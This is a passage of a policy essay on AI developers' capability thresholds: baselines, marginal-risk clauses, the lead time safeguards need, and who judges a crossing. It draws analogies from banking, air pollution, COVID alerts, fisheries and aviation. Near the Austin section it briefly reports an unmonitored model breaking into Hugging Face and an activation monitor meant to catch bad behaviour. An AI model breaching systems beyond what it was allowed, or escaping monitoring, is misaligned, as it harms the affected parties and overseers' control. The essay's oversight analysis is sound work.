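| Frozen | Anthropic, AI research, as worded in February 2026 | The pace of progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| Moving | OpenAI, marginal risk | What other developers have released |

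The choice of reference year affects what counts towards a threshold. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so help that GPT-4 could give counts towards OpenAI's biology threshold but not towards Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

Google's baseline does not specify a year, and it will become harder to observe. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, researchers could still block the control group from using language models. By 2030, even a control group without access may consist of people who learned biology from language models.

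A frozen baseline also stops distinguishing between models once they have all passed it. If every new model gives far more help than the tools of 2021, the threshold can keep safeguards in place, but the developer needs a higher threshold to decide when to add more.

### Five small steps

Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021. Each new model makes success 1.5 times as likely as the previous model did. The developer must respond when a model doubles the chance.

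| Model | Compared with the previous model | Compared with 2021 | Novice's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.5% |
| 2 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 2.3% |
| 3 | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 3.4% |
| 4 | 1.5 times | 5.1 times | 5.1% |
| 5 | 1.5 times | 7.6 times | 7.6% |

The second model triggers the response if the developer compares each release with the frozen baseline. No release triggers it if the comparison is with the previous model, even though the fifth makes a novice 7.6 times as likely to succeed as at the baseline. This happens because each release raises the standard for the next one.

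In general, if each model multiplies the chance by g, then n models multiply it by g^n. A trigger of T times the previous model never fires while g is smaller than T. A trigger of T times a frozen baseline fires at the first n for which:

n ≥ ln(T) / ln(g)

With T at 2 and g at 1.5, this gives 1.7, so the second model fires it.

Developers could also stay under a moving trigger by releasing models more often. Ten models that each multiply the chance by 1.22 raise it about as much in total as five that each multiply it by 1.5, and each step looks even more harmless. Developers could do this unintentionally. OpenAI said in 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve and deploy models more often than before.

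Anthropic's small trials with experts show how the choice of baseline can change a result. Claude Opus 4.5 had an uplift of 1.97 times, just under the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4 had an uplift of 1.82 times, so if the two trials are comparable, Opus 4.5 gave only 1.08 times as much help as Opus 4, which suggests a routine upgrade.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has changed the baseline for one threshold several times. Under the October 2024 wording, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a model could meet the threshold by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher or by dramatically speeding up the growth of "effective training compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). One year's growth had to equal two years' growth at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. In March 2025 the company split the two criteria into separate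 thresholds, one lower and one higher.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that threshold and kept only the comparison with 2018 to 2024. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the company had promised an "affirmative case" at the lower threshold, explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" at the remaining threshold, but does not promise to make one itself.

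Version 3.1, in April, replaced the fixed reference years with an estimate. Anthropic would now look for progress at twice the rate it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". The new version also restored an automation test but made it much harder, requiring that the models be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

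In July, version 3.4 added a second comparison. Progress must now be double the expected rate and also double the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI.

The comparisons in versions 3.1 and 3.4 give different results when progress would otherwise slow down. In Anthropic's illustration, normal progress is a ninefold gain in a year, from three times the computing power and three times the efficiency. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times. If a chip shortage would cut the yearly gain to threefold, but AI tools kept it at ninefold, AI would have doubled the rate, since two years at threefold also make nine. That would satisfy the comparison in version 3.1 but not the one in version 3.4, because ninefold is no faster than before.

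Anthropic made this change deliberately because it wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. If a slowdown elsewhere keeps cancelling the help from AI, overall progress may stay steady. But if the shortage behind the slowdown ended, progress would jump with the AI tools already in place, and the safeguards would have to catch up.

The wording does help keep the baseline from ratcheting up, since it excludes years in which AI has sped up progress. However, Anthropic decides which years those are, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

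OpenAI's simpler equivalent classes a model as Critical if it brings about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024, for several months running. If research sped up by 50% every year, it would pass five times the 2024 pace in the fourth year. Google's threshold is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without specifying which years to compare against. If Google's analysts compared each year only with the year before, they would never find the same research moving more than 1.5 times as fast.

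Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor for all three companies, based on whether AI progress breaks from a baseline trend. The choice of years for that trend strongly affects whether a break appears.

### A bank rule that follows a trend

Banking regulators chose a moving baseline. In 2010 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer. Banks build up extra capital during a lending boom, and regulators let them draw on it when the boom ends.

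The indicator is a country's total private credit as a percentage of its GDP. Regulators estimate the long-run trend of this ratio and subtract it from the current figure to get the gap. The guide for the buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 percentage points and reaches its maximum, 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, at a gap of 10. In between it rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

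If credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 144%, the gap is 6 percentage points and the buffer is 1.25%. A bank with €200 billion in risk-weighted assets would need €2.5 billion of extra capital.

A fixed limit on credit would have worked badly because credit tends to grow faster than the economy as a country gets richer, and normal levels differ widely between countries. Credit at 150% of GDP might be alarming in one country and ordinary in another.

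But the trend is hard to estimate in real time, because the latest years affect it most and nobody knows yet whether they belong to a boom. In the example, if later data raised the trend from 144% to 148%, the gap would shrink to 2 percentage points and the right buffer would have been zero. If they lowered it to 140%, the right buffer would have been the maximum. A revision of less than 3% up or down is therefore enough to take the buffer to either end of its range. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl, economists at the Federal Reserve, found in 2011 that later revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap itself. Mathias Drehmann and Kostas Tsatsaronis of the Bank for International Settlements replied in 2014 that the gap, even as estimated at the time, was the best single warning of banking crises across many countries.

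A long boom causes the ratchet problem too. If credit rises steadily for long enough, the trend rises with it and the gap closes, even though borrowers owe more than ever. After a crash, the inflated trend can keep the gap negative for years. The Bank of England raised the buffer to 1% in 2018, although Britain's gap was still deeply negative.

It could do so because the formula is only a guide. An authority that doesn't own the banks sets the buffer, and it can depart from the formula when the trend looks wrong. The trend also moves slowly because it rests on decades of credit data. A trend in AI progress would rest on only a few years of data, so recent models would raise it quickly. If the developer also chose the trend, I expect it would use that flexibility mostly to avoid triggering its own commitments.

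### Marginal risk

OpenAI's escape clause for a rival's unsafe release is a marginal-risk provision, which lets the company consider how much risk its model adds to what other models already create. When the framework appeared, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model of "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one. The clause's conditions make it narrower than this report suggests, but OpenAI's summary did not exclude Critical models.

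Google makes a similar comparison at a later stage. It uses a fixed baseline, the world without generative AI, to decide whether a model has reached a misuse threshold. The baseline can move when Google then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because it may consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected. If so, Google reasons, its own release is less likely to add much risk.

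The case for such provisions is that withholding something already available achieves little. If anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, an attacker whom Google turns away will use that model instead. Google's restrictions would then inconvenience honest users, such as vaccine researchers, while preventing few attacks. They might also send customers to a less careful developer.

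This depends on how easily attackers can switch. A downloadable model may need expensive hardware and some skill to run, and it may be worse at the one step where the attacker is stuck. Testers who can barely measure one model's uplift will struggle to show that two models offer the same amount.

The argument against a moving reference point is that every developer can use the others' lack of safeguards to excuse its own. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and an attacker needs only one without safeguards. If at least one model is unprotected, there are 100 attacks a year, and if all five are protected, there are 10. While the other four are unprotected, a company that adds safeguards prevents no attacks. Each company can therefore correctly show that its own marginal risk is zero, even though together they cause 90 attacks a year.

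OpenAI's conditions only partly limit the damage. Its safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's, but they can still fall to just above that level. The company must also judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk. Because this condition applies to each change separately, a series of small changes can all pass even if together they raise risk meaningfully.

Developers also have an incentive to judge the marginal risk small. Williams and Freund argue that keeping a pause commitment and then invoking its old escape clause would have encouraged Anthropic to call the added risk small even when it wasn't. Under the current policy, Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's share of the total risk is limited. If the company relies on marginal risk to go ahead while the industry's overall risk is high, it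 must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission. These rules make the argument more visible, but they don't set a limit on the industry's total risk.

### Clean air law

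The US Clean Air Act of 1970 led to absolute national limits on common pollutants. Environmentalists objected that a region with clean air could let it deteriorate until it reached the limit. In 1972 the Sierra Club persuaded a federal court that the government could not approve plans that permitted this. Congress added a second test to the law in 1977. In areas that meet the national limit, pollution may rise only by a set increment above a baseline.

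For nitrogen dioxide, the national limit is a yearly average of about 100 micrograms per cubic metre. The increment is 25 in most areas and 2.5 in large national parks. The stricter of the two tests applies.

| Area | Baseline | Baseline plus increment | National limit | Highest level allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countryside | 20 | 45 | 100 | 45 |
| Industrial town | 90 | 115 | 100 | 100 |
| National park | 20 | 22.5 | 100 | 22.5 |

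The baseline is broadly the level of pollution when the first large new plant in the area applies for a permit. Later plants use the same baseline. If the first plant in the countryside adds 15 micrograms and the second adds 10, they have used up the increment. A third that would add 5 cannot get a permit by showing that it pollutes less than its neighbours.

An AI version might set the baseline at the estimated 100 attacks a year that would succeed with the tools of 2021, and allow all developers together to add 50. Company A's model adds 30. Company B's is equally capable, but adds only 5 because most attackers who would use it already use A's. B may release it, which addresses the argument for marginal risk that developers shouldn't have to withhold what is already available. Company C's model would add 20, less than A's, but it would bring the total to 55, so C must add safeguards or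 wait. C can't justify a release by pointing to the other models, because they count toward the same limit.

The regulator also combines its tests differently from how Anthropic did in July. It refuses a plant that fails either of the two air tests. Anthropic's threshold counts as crossed only if AI progress exceeds both comparisons, so adding the second comparison made the rule looser.

Clean air law uses a version of the marginal-risk argument. Regulators generally treat a plant that adds less than 1 microgram of nitrogen dioxide to the yearly average as too small to contribute to a breach of the national limit, but ten plants that each add 0.9 micrograms would together add 9. To avoid this problem, an AI rule could not exempt small contributions, or would at least have to keep a running total of them.

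The two fields differ most when somebody has already broken the limit. Existing pollution makes air rules stricter for newcomers, whereas a rival's unsafe release makes OpenAI's rule looser. In an area that exceeds the pollution limit, a large new plant must obtain cuts from other polluters that at least cancel out its own emissions. This works for air because other plants can cut their emissions and the pollution then disperses. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them, so a developer cannot buy an equivalent cut. It could pay for defences, such as fixing vulnerable software, but it would be hard to show how many attacks that prevented.

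So the clean-air combination would address both arguments if one authority covered every important developer and could add up their contributions in a common unit. The expected-harm model is an attempt at such a unit, but it cannot yet produce a number for biological weapons. If a developer outside the system published a dangerous model, the argument for marginal risk would regain much of its strength.

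A single company could still adopt two parts of it now. It could report every model's uplift against the same frozen baseline, so that the public can see small increases add up. It could also name a level at which it will not use marginal-risk arguments, whatever its rivals release. OpenAI's Critical threshold is already a suitable level, and OpenAI would only need to exclude it from the escape clause.

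## Capability that grows faster than the response

Even a threshold with a frozen baseline is no use if models become dangerous before the safeguards are ready. After a model crosses the trigger point, evaluators have to notice, someone has to decide what their results mean, and engineers have to put safeguards in place. All of this has to be done before capability reaches the danger point.

The school faces the same problem on a small scale. Suppose 35°C is dangerous, the temperature climbs 2°C an hour, and the coach needs half an hour to get everyone indoors. The trigger then has to be 34°C. The school can subtract a fixed margin because the temperature rises by the same amount each hour. AI capability has tended to double over a fairly regular period, so a developer has to divide the dangerous level by the factor capability is expected to grow during the response.

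### The lead-time formula

If the safety buffer is the danger point divided by the trigger point, it has to be at least:

buffer = 2^(response time / doubling time)

Suppose a developer tests its models every three months, takes two months to run the tests and agree on the result, and needs another four to build safeguards. In the worst case, a model crosses the trigger just after a round of tests, and the safeguards are ready nine months later. That isn't unusually slow, since the laboratory trial with novices took about eight months from its first day to publication.

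Suppose also that models become dangerous once they can complete software tasks that take a person 40 hours.

| Doubling time | Buffer for a nine-month response | Trigger point | Buffer for a three-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.4 | 16 hours | 1.3 |
| 4 months | 4.8 | 8.4 hours | 1.7 |
| 89 days | 8.5 | 4.7 hours | 2.0 |

If a developer sets its trigger at 16 hours because it assumes capability doubles every seven months, and the true doubling time is four months, its safeguards will come much too late. Models would reach the danger point about five months after crossing the trigger, and would be at almost twice that level by the time the safeguards were ready.

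The formula assumes smooth growth, but models arrive in steps. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time on tasks of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later and managed about 12 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). That release multiplied the time horizon by about 2.4, enough to use up the entire buffer for a nine-month response at a seven-month doubling time. The true increase may have been much smaller or larger, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

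Task length is also only a rough proxy for danger. Nobody has shown that a model that can do 20-hour jobs is twice as dangerous as one that can do 10-hour jobs. A model might gain little dangerous ability over several doublings and then learn the one missing step of an attack. The formula is more useful for rejecting a bad rule than for choosing an exact trigger. For example, if the response takes two doubling times, a trigger at half the danger point is too late because it leaves only one.

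### Disputed growth rates

The seven-month figure comes from METR's study *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which covered six years of models. In January, METR (2026) repeated the calculation with more tasks, including 31 that would take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months, but the recent trend was much faster.

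Part of that speed came from changing the tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with the old set and 89 with the new one. This change would raise the buffer for a nine-month response from a factor of 5.7 to 8.5, even though the models were the same. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tracks hacking skills separately, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that its estimate of how long that length takes to double fell from eight months to 4.7 between November and February. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend, partly because it was running out of hard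 tasks. It had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Buffer for a nine-month response |
|---|---|---|
| METR, software, since 2019 | 196 days | 2.6 |
| METR, software, since 2023 | 131 days | 4.3 |
| METR, software, since 2024 | 89 days | 8.5 |
| AISI, hacking, as of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.2 |
| AISI, hacking, as of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 3.8 |
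| AISI, from METR's software data since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 4.4 |

The growth rate may still be easier to establish than the current level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), varied METR's assumptions about how long its tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A developer that wants to allow for both growth and this error has to multiply its growth buffer by 2.3, which raises a buffer of 4.8 to about 11.

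Growth may also have sped up since. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. If the conclusion is right, a trigger rule needs a much larger buffer. Doubling the speed of growth halves the doubling time and squares the buffer, so 4.8 becomes about 23.

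### Slower progress on real research

Most of these figures come from tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. It warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of its November update describes the difficulty: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

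The strongest counter-evidence comes from the success rates that OpenAI and Google have published for AI on their own research tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from these rates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks would give tasks 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

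Growth looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in March the company's agents succeeded at 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October they succeeded at 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. So the length of task that the agents complete about a quarter of the time at least doubled in seven months, unless staff had also begun to give them easier kinds of work.

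The success rate that should set off a trigger depends on the danger. A criminal who can attack a hundred companies needs only one success, so a hacking threshold should be based on what models can do occasionally. A threshold for automated research should be based on what they can do reliably, because one early mistake by an unsupervised system can waste weeks of work. Naam's figures therefore support a small buffer for automated research more strongly than for cyberattacks.

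### Austin's hospital triggers

Infections can double within days, so epidemics are a good test of whether trigger rules can work when growth is this fast, or only in slow systems such as fish stocks or bank lending.

In May 2020, Austin, Texas, adopted a COVID-19 alert system for a metropolitan area of about 2.2 million people. Its four stages were blue, yellow, orange and red, with some precautions at blue and a stay-at-home order at red. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, describe how they chose the thresholds.

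The indicator was the daily number of new COVID-19 patients in the area's hospitals, averaged over seven days. Case counts rose and fell with the amount of testing, and deaths came weeks too late to serve as the indicator.

1. The modellers simulated how the virus spread among people of different ages and levels of risk, and fitted the simulation to Austin's hospital data.
2. They assigned a cost to each stage. A day in one stage cost ten times as much as a day in the next milder one.
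3. They ran 300 random versions of the coming year and looked for the cheapest thresholds that kept at least 95% of them within the area's intensive-care capacity.

For the year from October 2020, this gave thresholds of 10 admissions a day for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red. With these thresholds, Austin had a 2.7% chance of running out of intensive-care beds in 300 new simulations. With France's thresholds, which were based on the share of intensive-care beds already occupied, the chance was 38%. With Harvard's criteria, which were based on new cases, the beds never ran out, but the city typically spent 42 days in red instead of 14.

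The system then faced a real surge. In October the hospitals cut their estimate of available intensive-care beds from 331 to 200, and the modellers lowered the orange and red triggers. Austin moved to red on 23 December. The number of intensive-care patients peaked just below 200 on 12 January.

By March 2021 the county had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas overall. This is weak evidence for the triggers, because Austin differs from the rest of Texas in other ways and Yang's co-authors include people from the city government. The January peak is better evidence, because the city responded in time with very little room to spare.

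Fast growth alone doesn't rule out a trigger. Suppose hospital admissions double every 14 days, and restrictions take ten days to affect them because people already infected keep falling ill. Admissions grow by a factor of 2^(10/14), or about 1.6, in those ten days, so the trigger needs a buffer of that size. A developer that takes nine months to respond to a capability that doubles every four months needs a buffer of about 4.8, even though the capability grows almost nine times more slowly than admissions.

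Austin could respond quickly because hospitals reported admissions every day, whereas AI evaluators get results weeks or months apart. The nearest equivalent in AI is a system OpenAI uses to check a model's internal activity while the model works, which is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. But it detects bad behaviour rather than growing ability. OpenAI also hadn't been running it on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated that model.

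The modellers also understood how the epidemic grew, and had months of local data on how far restrictions slowed it. Even so, an earlier two-stage version, in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, was fairly robust to uncertainty about future transmission but depended heavily on sheltering the people most at risk. AI evaluators have no comparable theory of how capabilities grow, only trend lines through a small number of models.

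Austin also had its response ready, since it had set out the stages in advance and had already used a stay-at-home order that spring. Each stage also slowed the epidemic. A filter on biology questions does not slow the next model's progress, but a pause in training does. If the developer in the earlier example stops training stronger models once it has confirmed a crossing, its buffer no longer has to cover the four months it needs to build safeguards. At a four-month doubling time, the buffer falls from 4.8 to 2.4.

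### When the wording goes out of date

Fast growth in capability can also make the text of a rule outdated. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By early 2026 they could browse the web, use computers and carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic had left its higher safety levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more, but it restructured the policy before reaching them. Constantin reports that OpenAI announced its own rewrite after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold, when most of the policy's text still dated from December 2023.

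New wording can become outdated just as quickly. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in July 2026. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that by November, Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had already crossed it. Forecasts offer limited help. In January, Cotra had predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but within two months she considered her software forecasts much too conservative.

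A developer that revises a threshold as a model reaches it knows what the capability looks like, but everyone involved also knows which wording would restrict the model. If a school reconsiders its heat rule on the morning of a cup match, when the temperature is 34.8°C, parents will doubt its reasons even if the new rule is better.

Scheduled reviews avoid some of this suspicion because the date doesn't depend on any particular model, but they have to be frequent. Between yearly reviews, capability would grow by a factor of about 3.3 if it doubled every seven months, 8 if it doubled every four months, and 17 if it doubled every 89 days. Anthropic's promise of a Risk Report every three to six months is closer to what is needed, although the report doesn't oblige the company to reconsider its thresholds. A developer could also schedule a review for each doubling of the indicator, so that reviews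 would come sooner if growth sped up.

Austin's modellers checked their assumptions every week and found only one reason to change the triggers, the loss of intensive-care beds. They made that change about two months before the city entered red. The goal, a 95% chance of having enough beds, stayed the same, so it was clear why fewer beds meant lower thresholds. The city waited to announce the change until admissions were rising, because it feared undermining public trust. A company that kept quiet about a change to its own limits would probably lose trust.

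An AI developer could copy the fixed goal and add its own rule about when revisions take effect. Stricter wording would apply immediately, but looser wording would apply only to models the developer had not yet begun to train. The developer could then not loosen the wording for a model that was already close to the threshold.

OpenAI's November proposal for industry-wide limits would tie revisions to evidence instead of a date. InfoCom reports that the limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grows. That would stop old limits from restricting models that developers had learned to control. But confidence is much harder to measure than hospital admissions, and a developer waiting to train its next model is likely to feel confident before others do.

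## Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

If limits can loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows, it matters a great deal whose confidence counts. Under the current safety frameworks it is the developer's, and the developer also has to pay for safeguards once a threshold is crossed and may lose revenue while building them.

### Pressure without dishonesty

A company can decide that a threshold has not been crossed because that answer suits it, even if nobody lies. Suppose that delaying a model would cost its developer 20 units. A catastrophe would cost the world 1,000, but only 100 of that would fall on the developer, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. By the cost-loss rule, the public would want a delay if the chance of catastrophe exceeded 2%, while the developer would benefit from one only if the chance exceeded 20%. An executive who honestly puts the chance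 at 10% therefore has a commercial reason to ask for more evidence before declaring that the threshold has been crossed.

Asking for more evidence can bias the result. Suppose a model has crossed the threshold, and each test has a 20% chance of missing this. If the developer runs one test and accepts the result, it wrongly clears the model 20% of the time. If it looks for faults in every unwelcome result and retests, running up to three tests in all, it wrongly clears the model 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). There may be a good reason for each retest, such as a bug in the test environment, but people seldom look for bugs when they get the result they hoped for.

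Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy, has said he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone, which he thought could badly damage the company and do the public little good.

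He also wrote that he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. He may be right, but he works for the company and was explaining why it had loosened its commitments. Outsiders who cannot see the evidence cannot tell a sound negative finding from a convenient one. This is a problem for honest developers too, because outsiders have no more reason to trust their findings than anyone else's.

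Anthropic's remedy was to make the consequences of a finding milder. Its Risk Reports describe the level of risk without committing the company to pause, and Karnofsky expects it to be easier to be honest under those conditions. He is probably right, but a finding with no consequence is no longer part of a trigger rule. The alternative is to keep the consequence and have someone who wouldn't bear it decide whether the threshold has been crossed. American fisheries moved in that direction in 2006, whereas in aviation, manufacturers had been gaining a larger role in certifying their own aircraft.

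### Fishery scientific committees

Eight regional councils manage fishing in American federal waters. Some members are state and federal officials, but many others fish commercially or for sport, or represent people who do. Until 2006, a council could set a catch higher than its scientific advisers said a stock could bear. Congress then amended the main fisheries law, the Magnuson-Stevens Act, to bar a council from setting an annual catch limit above the level recommended by its scientific and statistical committee.

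The work passes through several hands.

1. Scientists, many of them government employees, survey the stock and estimate its size.
2. The scientific committee reviews the assessment and recommends a maximum catch, after allowing for uncertainty.
3. The council sets the limit at or below that maximum and decides who may catch what.
4. The federal government approves the plan and enforces it.

If the committee recommends 9,600 tonnes, the council can choose 9,600 or 8,000 but not 9,700. The fishing industry keeps its influence over policy questions, including how much risk of overfishing to accept, but it can't override the committee on how many fish there are.

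Overfishing has fallen since then. The federal fisheries service listed 41 stocks as subject to overfishing in 2007, about 17% of those whose status it knew, and 21 in 2023, about 6%. The committees deserve only part of the credit, because the same amendment made annual limits compulsory, required a response when boats exceeded them and set a deadline for ending overfishing.

The committees can also be wrong. In a 2008 assessment, scientists thought that cod in the Gulf of Maine were recovering. A new assessment in 2011 found the stock in very poor condition, so the catches based on the 2008 assessment had been far too high. Giving the decision to scientists removes a motive for error, but it doesn't make the surveys more precise.

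Each council appoints the members of its own scientific committee, so the committee's independence comes from other arrangements. The law limits membership to government employees, academics and independent experts, and the council can't promote or dismiss most of them from their ordinary jobs. Public money pays for much of the research. Boats and dealers must report catches, and the committees meet in public. A council would find it hard to hide or ignore a recommendation it dislikes.

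### Boeing's delegated certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of American airliners. It lacks the staff to check everything itself, so the law lets it authorise some of a manufacturer's employees to act on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work while the company was developing the 737 MAX. Boeing selected them and paid their salaries, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them.

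The MAX had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down if a sensor reading suggested the aircraft was climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing made the system more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. Key FAA staff did not fully understand the change. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly activated MCAS. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

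The House of Representatives' transportation committee found in its final report, published in September 2020, that some of the authorised employees had known of safety concerns and not passed them on to the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, for example, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its authorised employees, 39% of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists after Boeing objected.

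The FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became extremely safe, so delegation alone doesn't explain the 737 MAX crashes. Delegation works best when the regulator knows which parts of a design are new and dangerous, and reviews those itself. With MCAS, the FAA depended on Boeing to tell it what deserved attention.

Congress tightened the system in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer chooses and by barring supervisors from interfering with their work. But an expert panel found in 2024 that Boeing could still retaliate against them through decisions about pay and layoffs.

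An AI developer's safety team, like Boeing's certifiers, works for the company whose product it assesses. But Boeing's certifiers also had a duty to the FAA. When an AI safety team decides that a model is below a threshold in the company's framework, it usually answers only to the company's leaders.

### What an outside determiner needs

The differences between the fishery committees and the FAA suggest four conditions for an independent determination. Whoever decides needs access to the evidence, including evidence the developer would not volunteer, and funding that doesn't depend on the answer. They also need enough expertise to notice when a test is weak, and the power to publish a conclusion the developer dislikes. For a trigger rule to work, their finding must also bind the developer.

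The FAA had legal authority and public funding but lacked crucial information about MCAS, while Boeing's certifiers had that information but worked for Boeing. Being strong on one condition therefore can't make up for being weak on another.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence on auditor funding. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that the auditors often recorded levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a randomly chosen half of about 470 factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution. The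 researchers made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the payment alone contributed, but the auditors' skills and equipment had not changed.

The funding problem in AI may extend beyond fees for a particular test. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks signed a public statement against Anthropic in November 2026 and claimed that many safety groups privately agreed with it but feared losing relationships or future funding. Nobody has verified the claim, and Hendrycks was campaigning against the company. But such a fear would be hard to detect from outside, because its main effect would be to keep groups from speaking up.

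In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. They also asked that no developer own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or base its pay on what it finds.

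The signatories want several evaluation organisations in each company, with different expertise and the freedom to report disagreements. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board and publish their findings and evidence. The company could redact material to protect, for example, customers' privacy or public safety, but only for a limited time. If an evaluator used reasonable methods and reached an unflattering conclusion, the company could not sue it, and its funding would have to continue.

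Several signatories lead evaluation groups that would gain work from these arrangements. That is a reason to examine the details, although the conditions would also restrict how those groups earn money. More importantly, the letter includes no condition that would make an evaluator's findings binding. Even if an evaluator had full access, secure funding and complete freedom to publish, a developer could still release a model that the evaluator had concluded was over a threshold.

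### The candidates

The table compares the main candidates as of early December 2026, with a fishery committee for reference.

| Determiner | Access | Funding | Expertise | Power to publish | Does the finding bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery scientific committee | Good, with compulsory catch reports | Mostly public | Strong | Meets in public | Yes, by law |
| Developer's leaders and board | Full | The developer | Strong, through staff | The developer decides | Under its own policy |
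| Outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo | By agreement | Donations, grants or fees | Strong but scarce | Subject to redaction | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | Public | Strong | Publishes selectively | No |
| US government testing centre | By agreement | Public but small | Has lost staff | Has stopped publishing | No |
| EU AI Office | Legal power to demand it | Public | Growing, can appoint experts | Limited by confidentiality | Yes, within the EU |
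| Auditors under state law | Compulsory in Illinois from 2028 | Depends on state standards | Untested | Depends on state rules | Audits cover compliance |

Unlike an outside evaluator, a developer's board can see everything and stop a release. But directors have a duty to the company and learn about a model mainly from the staff who built it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is one attempt to give people without a financial stake authority over the business, but they still rely on the company for evidence.

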